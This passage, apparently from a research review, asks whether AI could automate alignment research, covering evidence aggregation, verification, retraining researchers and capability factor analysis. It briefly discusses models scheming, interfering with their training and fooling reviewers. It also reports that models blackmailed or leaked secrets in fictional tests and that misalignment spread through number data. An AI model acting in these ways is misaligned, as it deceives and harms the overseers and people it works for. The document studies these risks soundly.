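Even if every paper is sound, researchers can combine their results wrongly. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain test, and a dangerous model passes it one time in ten. A pass on one such test multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 10. If researchers start from even odds and the model passes three independent tests of this kind, the odds that it is safe become 1,000 to 1, and the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. But if the tests share a flaw, so that any model that passes the first will pass the others, the three passes count as one and the chance of danger is about 9%.

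Researchers usually won't know whether their tests share a flaw. The last column of this table assumes a 5% chance that all the tests rest on a false theory, in which case every model passes them, safe or not.

| Tests passed | Chance of danger if the tests are independent | If they count as one test | If there is a 5% chance of a shared false theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9% | 5% |
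| 10 | one in ten billion | 9% | 5% |

In the last column, going from three tests to ten barely reduces the danger, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from the theory. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same explanation of why AI models behave as they do. Researchers would learn more by testing that explanation than by writing an eleventh paper.

Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal what they share. Suppose you toss two coins and record the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Evidence from different papers can be related in the same way. It can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

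Combining related judgements looks like a demanding skill, but it isn't peculiar to alignment. Forecasters do it, and so do engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to operate). Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from both, including a type of diagram that shows how pieces of evidence depend on one another. However, forecasters can check whether events they forecast at 5% happen about 5% of the time, while alignment researchers can't check their judgements about superintelligence this way because there are no past cases to compare with.

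### Tests that nobody can safely run

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Griffin (2026) explains that this feedback is missing because more direct tests are often less safe. The most direct way to test a drug is to give it to patients, but they may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not hold in people.

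In capabilities research, the trade-off is milder. Griffin imagines a company that trains an AI to make money. The AI starts with a pretend trading account, moves to a real one, and finally tries to raise the value of a whole business by any legal means. Each step is more direct and riskier than the last, but even at the final step a reckless company could fail several times and learn from its failures.

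The equivalent test for alignment would be to release a superintelligence and see whether it turned on people. Griffin's point is only about the danger of getting this feedback, and he doesn't claim that building more capable AI is safe. His argument doesn't require alignment researchers to have an unusual talent. Two equally able people could work in the two fields, and only the one building more capable AI would find out whether their best idea was right.

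How much this matters depends on how far lessons from today's models carry over to much more capable ones. If each model differs only slightly from the one before, laboratories can learn from each release before risking the next. One reader of Griffin's note thought progress had been continuous so far and found this encouraging. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can still learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then.

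### Can people judge research they couldn't do?

If direct tests are too dangerous, people will have to judge an AI's alignment research by reading it. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) doubts that they can. He refers to a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth expects a laboratory that asks AI to solve alignment to be in the client's position.

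Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model only continues the text as similar text on the internet would continue. Colleagues inspect its internals and report, correctly, that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. None of them notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one. Since the person delegating the work doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, trial and error can't help, and a more expert AI does little to help either. He advises people who hope to delegate alignment to learn more about it themselves, because even partial understanding helps.

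Christiano disagrees about how hard the judging is, and argued in a 2022 post that in almost any area of research and development, verifying an idea is "much, much easier" than coming up with it. A reviewer of Wentworth's post made a similar objection, adding that if the principle that verification is easier were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment could not convince anyone else that they had.

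People had already argued about this in the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's 2022 proposal. One critic pointed out that if developers train an AI to write proposals that impress reviewers, they also reward it for fooling them. Another participant calculated that if 2²⁰⁰ documents would look promising to a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, a promising document picked at random has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of working. An opponent replied that the same calculation would imply that human researchers almost never succeed, and that they don't pick documents at random either. The critic answered that people can observe their own reasoning, so they can trust the process that produced a proposal as well as the proposal itself.

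The thread's most useful example is cryptography. One participant thought that recognising a good cipher was clearly easier than inventing one. Another replied that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning which attacks a good cipher has to withstand. Judging a cipher is fairly easy now because cryptographers spent decades learning how, though nobody can prove that AES is secure. Both participants can be right, but if alignment is where cryptography was before those decades, its reviewers still have to learn most of what they need to judge the work.

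In the discussion, Leike said it was unlikely that people can reliably reject bad alignment proposals by themselves. He was fairly optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistants can judge proposals better than people with AI assistants can produce them. He cared much more about rejecting bad proposals than about recognising every good one, because a laboratory can make up for missed ideas by using more computing power to generate new ones.

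Wentworth and Christiano are partly answering different questions, because judging a proposal could be a hundred times easier than inventing it and still be too hard for the people who have to do it. Wentworth is too pessimistic about work that people can test, since someone who could never have invented a lie-detecting probe can still count the lies it misses. But Christiano's evidence comes from research and development, where people usually test ideas before long, and he accepts that the highest-level questions in alignment will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. His principle therefore has the least support for the research that Carlsmith calls conceptual.

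### How poor checking can cause a lack of skill

Both explanations can be true, because being unable to check a model's work can lead to a real lack of skill. Developers improve a model by rewarding its better attempts, so it learns most where they can tell which attempts are better.

Systematic mistakes by graders do more harm than random ones. Suppose 101 graders independently compare two ways to analyse an experiment, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a model can learn a lot from unreliable graders. But if a common misconception lowers each grader's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding graders makes a wrong majority even more likely. The model would then learn the misconception. This is why Bowkis and colleagues define hard-to-supervise tasks by systematic error rather than by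 disagreement.

An AI trained like this could be excellent at capabilities research and poor at alignment research even if both required the same kind of intelligence. Poor philosophical judgement may have the same cause, since reliable feedback on it is especially scarce. Whatever the cause, a laboratory that needs alignment research would still be missing the skill. To develop it, the laboratory would have to improve the feedback during training, because better reviewers at the end could only reject the AI's bad work.

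Another hope is that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, but fears it may only happen in much more powerful models, which are more likely to scheme. Some people are encouraged that models write well even though nobody has a formula for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that readers can reliably tell good writing from bad, so writing is easy to supervise even though it is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues also consider training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model may just become very good at predicting a flawed measurement.

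Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones is another way to improve the feedback, and most proposals for scalable oversight rely on it. But experts may also disagree about the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about one that is really misaligned. Someone also has to combine the answers, which brings back the problem of shared flaws. Bowkis and colleagues still think the method is useful if each smaller question is easier than the original, but they don't know how often that is true in alignment.

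Researchers could find out which explanation is right by giving an AI conceptual problems whose answers the examiners know and the AI doesn't.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The AI does as well as on ordinary research problems of similar difficulty | it has the skill, and people lack a way to check its work |
| It does worse, but catches up after training with reliable feedback | poor feedback caused the gap |
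| It does worse, and reliable feedback barely helps | the work needs an ability that the AI's training did not develop |

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several sources of such problems, for measuring what AI agents can do and for improving oversight. Examiners could use questions that a specialist can settle but other people can't. They could also take a finished research project too recent for the model to know about, give the model the notes, code and minutes from halfway through, and compare its continuation with people's. To test whether a model can combine related evidence, they could ask it to predict groups of connected events. Carlsmith also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, which would give examiners a known answer in a field that has few.

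The history of alignment research could provide more realistic problems. Developers could train a model only on text written before 2018, show it the proposal for AI debate and other untested ideas from that time, and compare its judgments with what later experiments found. Training a separate model for this would be expensive, and the test would cover only ideas that experiments could eventually settle. A model that judged those ideas well might still be bad at judging arguments that people have to accept or reject before any experiment is possible.

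## How well do strong machine learning researchers do when they turn to alignment?

Until developers test AI systems in this way, the closest evidence comes from people who changed fields. If alignment takes only ordinary research skill, strong machine learning researchers should do well at it once they have learned the background, but many should struggle if it takes an unusual ability.

When OpenAI recruited for its superalignment team in July 2023, it predicted that great machine learning experts would be "critical" to solving alignment, even if they had never worked on it. It was optimistic because early experiments had produced promising ideas, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. These are reasons to expect success in work that experiments can test.

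Yudkowsky had predicted the opposite a year earlier in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that nobody can pay geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work from them. He argued that they had proved themselves in fields where people can soon tell whose results are good, and that they might do worse without that feedback. He thought they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties are or be able to tell good work from bad.

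He conceded that very talented people have a better chance than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, interested in the problem and have done the reading. He also imagined a better world in which half the people going into string theory had chosen alignment and made real progress. So his claim is that success in other fields is a poor guide to who will be good at alignment research, though some outsiders could still learn it.

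The answer affects how fast the field could grow. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2023 and at least 100,000 machine learning researchers. If 1% of the machine learning researchers could switch successfully, the field would more than quadruple. If Yudkowsky is right, most of those 1,000 newcomers would add little, and it would be hard to tell which ones did add something.

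### What employers want

In early 2024, the training programme MATS interviewed 31 people, including researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the kinds of people safety teams need. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, describes two main types of researcher. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results. "Connectors" develop original ideas and use them to decide which experiments are worth running. The report also describes "Amplifiers", who mainly manage people and projects.

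Safety teams at the large laboratories most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine learning background, because they had a backlog of experiments. Nearly all Iterators had first proved themselves in another field, often as engineers, though they could need six months or more to learn AI safety. Hiring Connectors from outside was "nearly impossible", because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. Recognising a good Connector usually took several experts weeks of conversation. A few interviewees thought a measure of general intelligence or a programming test would be enough, but most did not.

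Long training would explain this as well as a separate skill would, just as it explains why hospitals can't hire surgeons from outside medicine. Employers also didn't complain of a shortage of Connectors. Most small organisations exist to pursue their founder's ideas and don't want another person with a different plan.

When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, teams still preferred Iterators. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the running of experiments. MATS called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Interviewees said that three-month fellowships are often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

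### What retraining programmes have achieved

Courses can teach the experimental tools quickly. ARENA, a London course for people moving into technical AI safety, spends about a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models. Its early 2026 group had 29 participants, including seven software engineers. ARENA reports that participants' average rating of their own interpretability skills rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10. The next group, of 26, included more scientists, from fields such as neuroscience and particle physics, and ARENA reports a rise from 3.7 to 6.4. These are self-ratings made after a course the participants enjoyed, so they are weak evidence. Six of the 26 had full-time alignment or safety jobs lined up by the end, but all six had their offers before the course began.

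ARENA prefers applicants who are likely to work on safety rather than on general AI development, because the skills it teaches are useful for both. Empirical alignment research and capabilities research share most of their tools.

Fellowships give better evidence because people have to produce research. Anthropic runs a four-month programme that requires neither a PhD nor machine learning experience, and it says that people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have done well there. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined Anthropic to work on safety full-time. The programme produced the auditing tool Petri. It also produced the finding that a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on number sequences written by a model with that preference, provided that both started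 from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, even after researchers filter the numbers.

However, the programme covers only empirical research, and fellows choose and shape their projects from suggestions by Anthropic's researchers. The fellows' record shows that newcomers can do good experiments on a question that an experienced person has found for them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could have found the question themselves.

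MATS, which has a longer record, reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, about 64% of 106 alumni had published something since the programme, and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. MATS cautions that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

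At least a few MATS alumni have gone from training in alignment research to jobs in capabilities research. In an earlier survey of 72 alumni, which Richards summarises, 78% were doing alignment research and one person was working on capabilities. MATS later counted three alumni in capabilities, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the large first stage of training that gives a model most of its general abilities.

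### Do good programmers make good alignment researchers?

None of these figures separates strong machine learning researchers from everyone else. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* comes closest to making that comparison. It is part of an unsigned analysis from May 2026, published outside the programme's own website, and compares applicants' scores on a standard programming test with the ratings mentors later gave them as fellows. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and ratings ranked people in the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated.

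| MATS cohort | Fellows | Correlation between test score and mentors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 71 | +0.02 |

The three results average about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so among these fellows better programmers were at most slightly better researchers. The test did predict who got in, since a randomly chosen accepted applicant would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one between 70% and 78% of the time.

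Programming skill may still matter, because mentors rated only people whom MATS had admitted. Those admitted with low programming scores probably had other strengths, such as research experience, which can hide the benefit of programming well. A programming test also measures only part of what makes a strong machine learning researcher. Adding other information from the applications, such as education and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence, predicted ratings better. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. Each calculation included fewer than 70 people, so even these modest figures are probably too high.

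The ratings can't reveal a separate alignment skill either. Mentors scored fellows on technical skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission, but a single overall score accounts for 60–70% of the variation. MATS (2026) attributes this to a halo effect, in which mentors who like one thing about a person rate everything else highly too, though one ability might also lie behind all four scores. The same analysis found that mentors favour different people even within empirical alignment research. Those in interpretability gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those in AI control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills.

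### Three people who changed fields

Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, made the most prominent move from capabilities research. He made alignment his main research focus when he began to lead the new team with Leike. The team's first major result came from an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Pavel Izmailov, whose earlier work had won awards at a leading machine learning conference, helped present it at an OpenAI event. Expertise in training models was clearly useful for this experiment. But the team also included OpenAI's existing alignment researchers, so it is unclear whether the newcomers could have posed the research question alone. Sutskever left OpenAI before anyone could learn much more from his move.

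Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had spent most of his career on the capabilities and limits of quantum computers, joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2022 for two years. Within months he had invented a way to watermark text written by a language model. The model normally gives each possible next word a probability, *p*, and then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method instead uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a number *r* between 0 and 1, then picks the word with the highest *r*^(1/*p*). Readers without the key notice nothing, because each word still comes up with probability *p*. Someone with the key can see that the chosen words have unusually high values of *r*.

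OpenAI never used Aaronson's watermarking method, though Google DeepMind uses a very similar one. Some of his alignment colleagues told him that they cared about stopping a superintelligence, not about catching students who cheat. He replied that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether people can mark an AI so that its output is always recognisable. His own watermark doesn't achieve this, because a student can ask for an essay in French and have another program translate it.

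Aaronson already had the mathematics he needed, but he has struggled to find problems to use it on. He calls this his "central difficulty" in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, and says he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute. OpenAI had recruited him partly in the hope that famous theorems could help with AI debate. These theorems show how a weak but trustworthy verifier can check the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy machine. But they apply only to claims stated mathematically, and Aaronson suspects that turning "this AI will be nice" into mathematics is most of the problem. His group now asks alignment researchers to send it questions. He and a student recently worked on one from Paul Christiano. They didn't answer it, but they worked out which neural networks it makes sense to ask it about.

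Aaronson's view of the field is close to Yudkowsky's in one respect. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), he argued that scientists need either data or a clear mathematical theory as an external check on whether they are wrong. He thought alignment had neither until very recently. But he concluded that this was an exciting time to start, and advised people to begin wherever they could make progress.

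Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's, also came from quantum computing. According to Aaronson, he worked part-time on AI safety during his PhD, then switched to it completely, helped start OpenAI's safety group and later founded the Alignment Research Center. There he helped formulate the vault problem. His career shows that someone trained in a field with quick, clear feedback can learn to pose alignment problems. He also fits Yudkowsky's exception, because he was young and interested, and had years to think about the subject.

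### Which prediction holds, and does it apply to AI?

People who move into alignment have chosen to, and programmes then accept only a small share of them. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. If 80% of the people it accepts do well, that is 96 people. The applicants it rejected might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the share of applicants capable of alignment research could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

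Rejection is also poor evidence of how well machine learning researchers do at alignment. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years of experience, who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had ever made. But they came from law and policy as well as technology. MATS also attributes much of the difficulty to a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers.

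Success is also hard to judge, because alignment researchers do the mentoring, reviewing and hiring. Yudkowsky thinks most of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field can't recognise real progress, so he would give little weight to a fellow's publications. His own test is whether someone could have written *AGI Ruin* without prompting. Almost nobody but him passes that test, so nobody else can check the result.

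For empirical alignment research, OpenAI's prediction has held up well. People with no background in alignment have produced experiments and tools that the field uses, often within months, as long as someone experienced helped them choose the question. Yudkowsky's prediction is more plausible for choosing questions and for conceptual research, where employers can rarely hire from outside the field and even Aaronson found it hard to get started. But these difficulties could reflect a need for long training rather than a rare talent, and conceptual work takes too long to show up in the results of a four-month fellowship.

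An automated alignment researcher would already be trained on much of the literature that newcomers spend months learning. But it would probably need experienced people to supply research questions, as the fellows did. MATS has about 100 mentors for every 120 fellows, and at that ratio 10,000 copies of a model would need more than 8,000 mentors.

A human team can also manage when only a few of its members have an unusual skill. *Security Mindset*, by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, reports that most software engineers found it hard to learn to think about failures, but one or two "champions" in a team greatly improved its chances. A laboratory that uses only copies of one model can't count on having such members, because the copies probably share their blind spots.

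Excellence at machine learning may be weaker evidence of alignment research skill in an AI than in a person. People usually become excellent at machine learning by using general abilities, such as reasoning carefully and noticing when they are confused, that also help them in other fields. A model may have become excellent by practising on automatically scored tasks, and that practice may not help it elsewhere.

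## Do AI abilities rise together, or can one skill lag?

If practice on one kind of task makes a model better at many others, models that do well on one test should do well on most tests. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on the rest. Researchers have since applied his method, factor analysis, to AI models and usually found the same pattern. This pattern makes it more likely that alignment skill will improve as models become more capable, but it could improve and still be far behind other skills.

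### One number behind many scores

Factor analysis treats each test score as the sum of two parts:

score = loading × general factor + part specific to the test

The general factor is a single number for each model that represents its ability across all the tests. Each test has a loading, which is higher the more its scores depend on the general factor. Researchers express scores as standard deviations above or below the average model so that they can compare tests with different scales.

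Suppose a coding test has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor and a test of comic writing has a loading of 0.4. A model that is two standard deviations above average on the general factor should score about 1.8 standard deviations above average in coding (0.9 × 2) and 0.8 above average in comic writing (0.4 × 2). If it scores only 0.3 above average in comic writing, the 0.5 shortfall is specific to that test and could be a real weakness or bad luck.

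Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in models' scores that the factor explains, which is 81% for coding and 16% for comic writing. Even at 81%, a model can be better or worse at coding than the factor predicts. If the unexplained part of the coding score follows a bell curve, models two standard deviations above average on the factor will mostly score between 0.9 and 2.7 standard deviations above average on the coding test.

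Nobody can measure the factor directly, so researchers infer the loadings from the correlations between tests. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, here 0.36. Researchers choose the loadings that best match all the correlations at once. Many studies of AI use a similar calculation called principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. Researchers then use this "first component" as the general factor.

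### How strong is the general factor?

The first studies of language models disagreed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). It covered only 29 models, and reported that the three factors fitted the data somewhat poorly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covered 591 models and found a strong general factor. So did *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which studied models not yet trained to follow instructions.

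Later studies mostly agree with these two. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found a large first component among chatbots. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor on which every test loaded above 0.76. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the largest share of all, but used the fewest models and tests.

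| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% by the first component |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 71% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
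| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

In people, the general factor usually explains 40–50% of the variation in test scores. The percentages for AI are higher, but they depend heavily on which tests and models are included. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflicting findings of three factors and one factor as an example of what happens when a set of tests is not diverse enough. Psychologists spent decades working out which tests would cover human intelligence, and AI may need different ones.

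Even the three factors Burnell and colleagues identified were partly related, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.51. But the researchers found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), so developers can apparently improve one broad ability while making another worse.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built its Capabilities Index on the idea of a general factor. The index combines results from 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve that predicts a model's result from its index score. Models can score above or below the curve, and Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in these differences.

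In that analysis, the first component explained only about half the variation. A second component, barely distinguishable from chance, separated models good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that this reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents, which did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A company's priorities can therefore affect its models' abilities, though only slightly.

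### Comparing very different models exaggerates the factor

Part of the general factor appears only because researchers compare old or small models with new or large ones. Suppose older models average 30 points on each of two tests and newer models average 70. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between the two tests is zero. Across equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation is 0.8, because 400 of the 500 units of variance on each test come from the difference between generations.

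Ren and colleagues found that ranking models by the computation used to train them gives almost the same order as ranking them by general capability, with a correlation of 0.97 for models without chatbot training. The general capability factor may therefore largely reflect how much computation went into training.

Epoch AI warns that its own data has the same problem. The median correlation between its benchmarks is 0.73, and it is nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). But some benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any task. Benchmarks that cover only recent models are more likely to rank them differently.

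Krakauer tried to remove this effect by looking at one period at a time. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. He reads this as growing specialisation. But the earlier period has eight models and the later one has four. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

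Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that such small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly picked seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the picks gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

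The exaggeration matters most to someone choosing between models of the same generation, because the one that leads on coding may not lead on anything else. It matters less to a laboratory that wants to know whether its next, much larger model will be better at alignment research than the current one, because that is a comparison between generations.

### A perfect correlation can hide a lag

Suppose someone could measure alignment skill on the same scale as Epoch's index. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models came out 14 months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025, so scores rose by about 17 points a year between them. The example below uses a round 15 points a year and compares three models released a year apart.

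| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 130 | 145 | 160 |
| Alignment skill, always 7.5 points behind | 122.5 | 137.5 | 152.5 |
| Alignment skill, rising half as fast | 122.5 | 130 | 137.5 |

In the second row, alignment skill stays six months behind general capability. In the third row, the gap grows from six months to a year and then to 18 months. In both rows, the correlation between the two is exactly 1, because correlation measures only whether the skills move together, not their average levels or how fast they rise. Factor analysis starts from correlations, so it is also unaffected by these differences, and alignment skill would have a very high loading in either row.

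A high correlation would be good evidence that larger models will be better at alignment research than smaller ones, but it would not show that a model able to automate capabilities research could also automate alignment research. With the fixed lag, if both jobs required a score of 150, models could automate capabilities research six months before alignment research. By the time a model's alignment skill reached 150, its general capability would be 157.5.

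The lag could also be fixed in months rather than points. This would happen if people needed six months to write and check the training examples for each new level of alignment skill. Doubling the pace of AI progress to 30 points a year would then leave the lag at six months but increase it from 7.5 points to 15. If the lag were fixed at 7.5 points instead, the same doubling would shorten it from six months to three.

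Measuring a real lag would be harder than this example suggests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that the size of a step on Epoch's index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, so a step from 130 to 137.5 may not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 157.5. There is also no natural way to decide which level of alignment skill corresponds to 150 points of general capability.

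Comparing models with human experts would avoid some of this. Researchers could record when AI first matches experts at capabilities research and when it first matches them at alignment research. But if human experts are still bad at alignment research, an AI could match them while being far from good enough, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

### Do safety tests follow general capability?

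Ren and colleagues came closest to asking how safety relates to the general factor. They gave each model a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then measured how strongly each of many safety tests correlated with that score. They wanted to prevent "safetywashing", in which a company presents gains in capability as progress on safety. They report all safety tests so that a higher score means a safer model.

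| Safety test | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday right and wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | answering science questions used in scalable oversight research | 0.78 |
| Three jailbreak tests | refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
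| MACHIAVELLI | not seeking power or doing harm in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

About half of the safety tests followed capability closely. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows tend to follow capability, while tests of its behavioral tendencies tend not to. They warn against relying on this rule without checking each test's correlation with capability, because small changes in a test can greatly affect the result. For example, two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy itself.

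These results are only indirect evidence about alignment research, because none of the tests in the table involves doing it. The knowledge tests are more relevant to skill, and their results suggest that understanding what people consider right or true improves with general capability. The sycophancy result is about behaviour, but a model that agrees with its reviewers more as it becomes more capable might produce worse alignment research than it is able to.

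Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of Ren and colleagues' analysis with newer models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses their code and data to select safety tests whose scores don't track general capability. It reports that, apart from the three jailbreak tests, most of the selected tests also had little correlation with one another. So there may be no general safety factor comparable to the general capability factor.

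Wang and colleagues ran an analysis similar to Ren and colleagues', using different tests and models from 2024 onwards. They measured capability with a general knowledge test (MMLU) and the science questions in GPQA. One of their safety tests put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. On this test, more capable models behaved slightly worse among 21 models, with a correlation of −0.44, but the correlation was only −0.16 among 40 models. For resisting jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 among 21 models to 0.34 among 41. Either change could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, also found almost no relationship between safe behaviour and users' ratings of the models, with a correlation of about 0.10. The newer evidence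 supports Ren and colleagues' finding that a model's capability doesn't reliably predict how well it behaves.

One of Wang and colleagues' tests, R-Judge, measures something closer to a research skill. A model reads records of what other AI agents did and decides which are unsafe, much as a researcher who studies oversight might. Among 20 models, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, which suggests that this skill rises with the others. But accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge, although that correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested.

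R-Judge also shows how easily a test can reward the wrong thing. Its official score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

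### Why alignment skill might lag, and why it might not

Epoch's analysis of the index describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on most tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of those tasks. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers spend money on improving every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

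Alignment skill is more likely to lag in the contingent world, where a skill improves only if someone invests in it. Alignment research attracts less investment than coding does. Software companies will pay for AI that programs better, but the main customers for AI that does better alignment research are the AI laboratories themselves. Good training examples and reliable feedback are also scarcer in alignment than in coding or cyber security, where a program can check whether the code or the attack works.

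In the deep world, these shortages would matter much less. Epoch gives the example of early large language models, which learned only to predict text from the web but soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Alignment research consists largely of reasoning, reading, writing and coding, which developers already train models to do. If reasoning transfers broadly, a model might need few examples of alignment research to become good at it. Carlsmith's argument that companies want AI to be good at careful science in general is another reason to think the shortages may matter less.

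Epoch sees the differences between Claude models and the rest as weak evidence for the contingent world. It considers the companies' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy data for each industry if general improvements were enough. But the spending is not conclusive, because training on one industry's tasks might still help with others. The truth is probably somewhere between the two worlds, in which case alignment skill would benefit somewhat from general progress but also need its own investment.

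Epoch suggests finding out which world is closer to the truth by testing models on an unusual task that they have not seen in training and checking whether the results follow the general factor. Conceptual alignment research would be a good candidate, but no standard set of tests measures it. The decision theory questions by Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues cover only one small part of this research.

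This gap also affects the general factor, because every test in these studies has answers that a person or a program can mark. The factor therefore describes how well models do on work that can be marked. If other work takes a different ability, more tests of the same kind would make the factor look more reliable without revealing the difference.

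## Does AI progress in mathematics carry over to alignment theory?

Mathematics is the easiest kind of work to grade, and AI became extremely good at it during 2026. Part of alignment research is mathematics. If the main difficulty in that part is proving theorems, laboratories may already have an AI with most of the necessary skill, but if it is deciding what to prove theorems about, an AI that solves famous problems could still contribute little.

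### How far AI mathematics has come

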